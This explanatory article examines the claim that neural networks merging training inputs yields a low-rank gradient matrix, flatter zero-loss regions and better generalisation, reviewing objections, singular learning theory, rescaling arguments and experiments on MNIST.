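Each row of the table is a column of G. The gradients agree for b and d because these come after the merger, where the network does the same calculation for all three inputs. They differ only for w, and the gradient for (2, 2) is the average of the other two. The rank is therefore 2, and the bound allows one free direction. Raising b by any amount and lowering d by four times as much moves along this direction and leaves all three outputs at 5. If the three gradients were independent, no such movement would be possible.

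When m inputs merge at a layer with p parameters before it, their gradients can differ in only p entries. The gradients therefore span at most p + 1 dimensions, and they must be linearly dependent if m is greater than p + 1. Hebbar's post uses the slightly too weak condition that m is greater than p. If we train on (1, 3) and (2, 2) alone, the two inputs merge after one parameter, so m is greater than p, but their gradients are independent.

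Real networks rarely meet this condition. A first layer that connects 784 pixels to 30 neurons has 23,550 parameters, so it would have to merge at least 23,552 training images to guarantee dependence. ReLU can produce dependence with far fewer merged inputs. If a whole layer outputs zero for several inputs, and still does after small parameter changes, then small changes to the parameters in that layer and earlier ones don't affect the network's output for those inputs, and these inputs have identical gradients. In the eight-input example, a layer that computes only ReLU(x − 3.5) outputs zero for 0, 1, 2 and 3, so these four inputs contribute at most one independent column.

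### Objections to the mathematics

In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah restated the result for linear regression. Each training example gives one equation for the N weights, and k independent equations leave N − k free directions. If five of the examples repeat what the others require, there are five more free directions than if all the examples were independent. Shah described this as only loosely like information loss, since those five examples "didn't matter".

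Linear models show a weakness in the argument. The gradient of a linear model's output with respect to its weights is the input, so any linear dependence between gradients comes from the data. For example, a model that computes x₁ + 2x₂ gives 7, 6 and 5 for the inputs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). It merges none of these inputs, but their gradients are still linearly dependent because they are three vectors in two dimensions.

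Spencer Becker-Kahn objected that the bound is a standard fact about smooth functions and uses nothing specific to neural networks, so it would be surprising if it led to a substantial conclusion about deep learning. This is a fair description of the bound, but the step from merging to shared gradients depends on the network having layers. Becker-Kahn also doubted that low rank necessarily indicates information loss, and warned that a loose enough definition of "information loss" would make the claim a restatement of low rank. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only a preliminary and that "indicates" meant something weaker than "implies", and asked for plausible causes of low rank other than information loss. The linear model is an example of such a cause. Hebbar has since given up the exact claim for practical networks, but suggested that a version with nearly dependent gradients might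 be salvageable.

The bound can also be too high. Suppose a network's output is θ³, where θ is its single parameter, and the target is 0. At θ = 0 the gradient is zero, so the bound allows one free direction, but the zero-loss set is a single point. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) proves that for almost all parameter settings of a ReLU network, the set of nearby settings with the same training outputs has exactly N − rank(G) dimensions. But the theorem allows exceptions on a set of zero volume, and the zero-loss set usually has zero volume itself, so the theorem may not cover the settings that training finds.

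Hebbar connected the rank with flatness using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss is the sum of squared errors and every error is zero, the Hessian equals 2GGᵀ, which has the same rank as G. Hebbar first claimed that the Hessian and G have equal rank at every local minimum. Becker-Kahn pointed out that outputs can sometimes change while the loss stays constant, and Hebbar then limited the claim to perfect fits in regression. A classifier trained with cross-entropy never reaches zero loss at finite parameter values, and Hebbar acknowledged largely ignoring this case.

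### Whether training prefers flat regions

Hebbar expected training to reach a zero-loss set from a larger region of parameter space if the set had more dimensions, other things being equal. The post compares dimensions instead of volumes because these sets generally extend to infinity.

Lucius Bushnaq, who had commented on a draft, replied that volumes become finite once we take into account which parameter values are likely at the start. The width of the region in directions that are not quite flat then matters a great deal. For example, suppose each of 100 parameters can vary over a range of length 1, and we compare two regions of low loss:

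- The first is flat in 90 directions and has a width of 0.01 in each of the other ten. Its volume is 0.01^10, or 10^-20.
- The second is flat in only 80 directions but has a width of 0.5 in each of the other twenty. Its volume is 0.5^20, or about 10^-6.

The region with fewer flat directions is about 10^14 times as large. If the loss grows as the square of the distance, the region with more flat directions would become the larger one only if we lowered the loss limit about 600-fold. Hebbar's own list of neglected factors includes these widths, the distance of a solution from the origin and, most importantly, the number of separate zero-loss sets.

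Hebbar's early experiments also went against the conjecture. In networks with about 20 parameters, trained on four examples, the dimension of the zero-loss set did not seem to predict which solution training would find. On very small data sets, adding parameters made training less likely to find a solution whose Hessian had less than full rank. Hebbar guessed that larger networks have many more of the less flat solutions, which together outweigh the flatter ones.

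A theorem from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, gives a firmer basis for a preference for degenerate solutions. It uses the learning coefficient λ, which describes how the volume of parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks, roughly as ε^λ. A lower λ therefore means that more nearby settings fit almost as well. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), when two solutions have similar training losses and the number of examples, n, is large, the comparison between them depends mainly on the difference in their coefficients multiplied by log n. If the coefficients differ by 5 and there are 1,000 examples, this term favours the solution with the lower coefficient by a factor of 1,000^5, or 10^15.

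The learning coefficient λ can reflect flatness that a count of flat directions misses. If the output is θ³, the squared error is θ⁶ and λ is 1/6. If the output is θ, λ is 1/2, although the loss is zero at only a single point in both cases. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that λ is at most half the difference in dimension between the parameter space and the zero-loss set, and equals this bound in deep linear networks. But the theorem that learning favours a low λ applies to Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit. Gradient descent follows a single path and need not favour a low λ.

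### Whether flat solutions generalise better

The usual argument is that a flat solution tolerates coarse rounding of its parameters, so it has a short description, which should limit overfitting. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that common measures of flatness can't support this argument without further conditions. In a ReLU network, as in the linear networks discussed earlier, scaling one layer's weights up and the next layer's down by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss.

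A network that computes b·ReLU(a·x), trained on a single input of 1 with a target of 1, fits perfectly for any positive a and b whose product is 1. The largest curvature of the loss is then 2(a² + b²), which is 4 when a = b = 1 and about 200 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling the weights like this can make the curvature arbitrarily large for any minimum whose Hessian is not zero. Volume is no better as a measure of flatness, because in a network with one hidden layer, every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers belongs to an infinitely large region of nearly constant loss.

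Rescaling does not change the rank of the Hessian, which is 1 in this example, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues proved that it does not change the rank of G. The objection therefore does not apply to Hebbar's measure. The learning coefficient does not depend on the choice of parameters either.

A different problem is that moving along a flat direction preserves only the training outputs. In the network with three parameters, the settings b = 2, d = −3 and b = 1, d = 1 lie on the same zero-loss line, so they fit the training data equally well. But for the new input (0, 1), the first setting gives −1 and the second gives 2, so at most one can be right.

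The argument also doesn't depend on the merged inputs having the same true label. A network that fits its training data perfectly can merge only inputs with the same training label, but that label may be random. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) constructs an arbitrarily flat solution for any choice of labels. Logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, flattens as a network becomes confident. Its curvature with respect to the score is 0.105 when the correct class leads by 2 and 0.00005 when it leads by 10. However, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to these solutions in the paper's experiments. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, flatness can imply generalisation in parts of the input range.

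Experiments on trained networks give mixed results on whether flatter solutions generalise better. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) contrasts a 2020 study that found a strong correlation between flatness and generalisation in most cases with a 2023 study that found one only for particular combinations of network and data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports both sharp and flat models that generalised perfectly on artificial tasks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the hypothesis that training tends to find large regions from the hypothesis that flat regions generalise better, and cites experiments in which flatter solutions seemed to generalise worse.

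Some newer measures do have a proven link to generalisation, under conditions. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, use a soft rank of the Hessian:

soft rank = Σ h / (h + μ)

where each h is the curvature along one principal direction and μ is the strength of weight decay. A direction counts for nearly 1 if its curvature is much larger than μ and for nearly 0 if it is much smaller, which partly answers Bushnaq's point about directions that are not quite flat. With μ = 0.01, curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.001 give a soft rank of 2.08, whereas the ordinary rank is 3. In the rescaling example, the curvature rises fifty-fold but the soft rank only goes from 0.998 to 1.000.

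Shoham and colleagues proved that the expected gap in loss approaches the soft rank divided by n as n grows, if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies and its errors are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. An overfitted network usually violates the first condition, and the gap then has another factor, which they say is essentially impossible to estimate from training data alone. They report that their measure still estimated the gap more robustly than the alternatives they tested.

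According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the expected error of Bayesian predictions, measured as a divergence from the true distribution, is close to λ/n for large n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. A model with 20 parameters and no degeneracy has λ = 10, which gives an error of about 0.01 with 1,000 examples. Degeneracy that halves λ also halves the error. This result, too, applies to averaging over many parameter settings, not to one trained network. It also doesn't show whether the degeneracy came from merged inputs.

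### The rank of G as a measure of merging

*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) calls the rank of G the batch functional dimension. An example from Bona-Pellissier and colleagues shows why this rank can't be used to measure merging. The network computes b·ReLU(a·x + c) + d on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. In the table, a and b are fixed at 1 and c varies.

| c | Hidden activations | Merged inputs | Rank of G |
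|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | none | 3 |
| −1.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 2 |
| −2.5 | 0, 0, 0 | all three | 1 |

A rank of 2 occurs both with and without a merger. In the first row, the gradients are dependent only because every input activates the neuron, which makes the network linear on this data. Merging can also leave the rank at its maximum, as it did for (1, 3) and (2, 2).

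The rank is the number of independent ways that small parameter changes can alter the network's outputs on the training data. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues tracked it in networks with three equally wide hidden layers, trained on 6,000 MNIST digits. With 30 neurons per layer, the rank fell steadily during training. When they added noise to the images, the network still fitted its training data, but its test error rose and the rank approached its maximum of 25,630. Replacing up to 4,500 labels with random ones raised the test error from 8% to 73%. The rank rose with the first 500 random labels and then levelled off. It rose more clearly in networks with 50 or 60 neurons per layer.

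These results suggest that harder tasks lead to a higher rank. But when Bona-Pellissier and colleagues widened the layers from 12 to 85 neurons, the rank on the training images rose while the test error fell from 10.1% to 5.8%. So when two networks differ in size, the one with the lower rank doesn't necessarily have the lower test error. The researchers say that a formal connection between rank and the generalisation gap is "still missing".

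Part of the fall in rank during training may also be a numerical artefact. A computer finds the rank of a matrix by treating very small values as zero, and the derivatives of class probabilities shrink as a network becomes more confident. The computed rank can then fall even if the gradients remain independent, much as coarse bins make distinct activations look merged. The experiments did not count how many training images shared their activations at any layer, so they don't show whether merging contributed to the fall.
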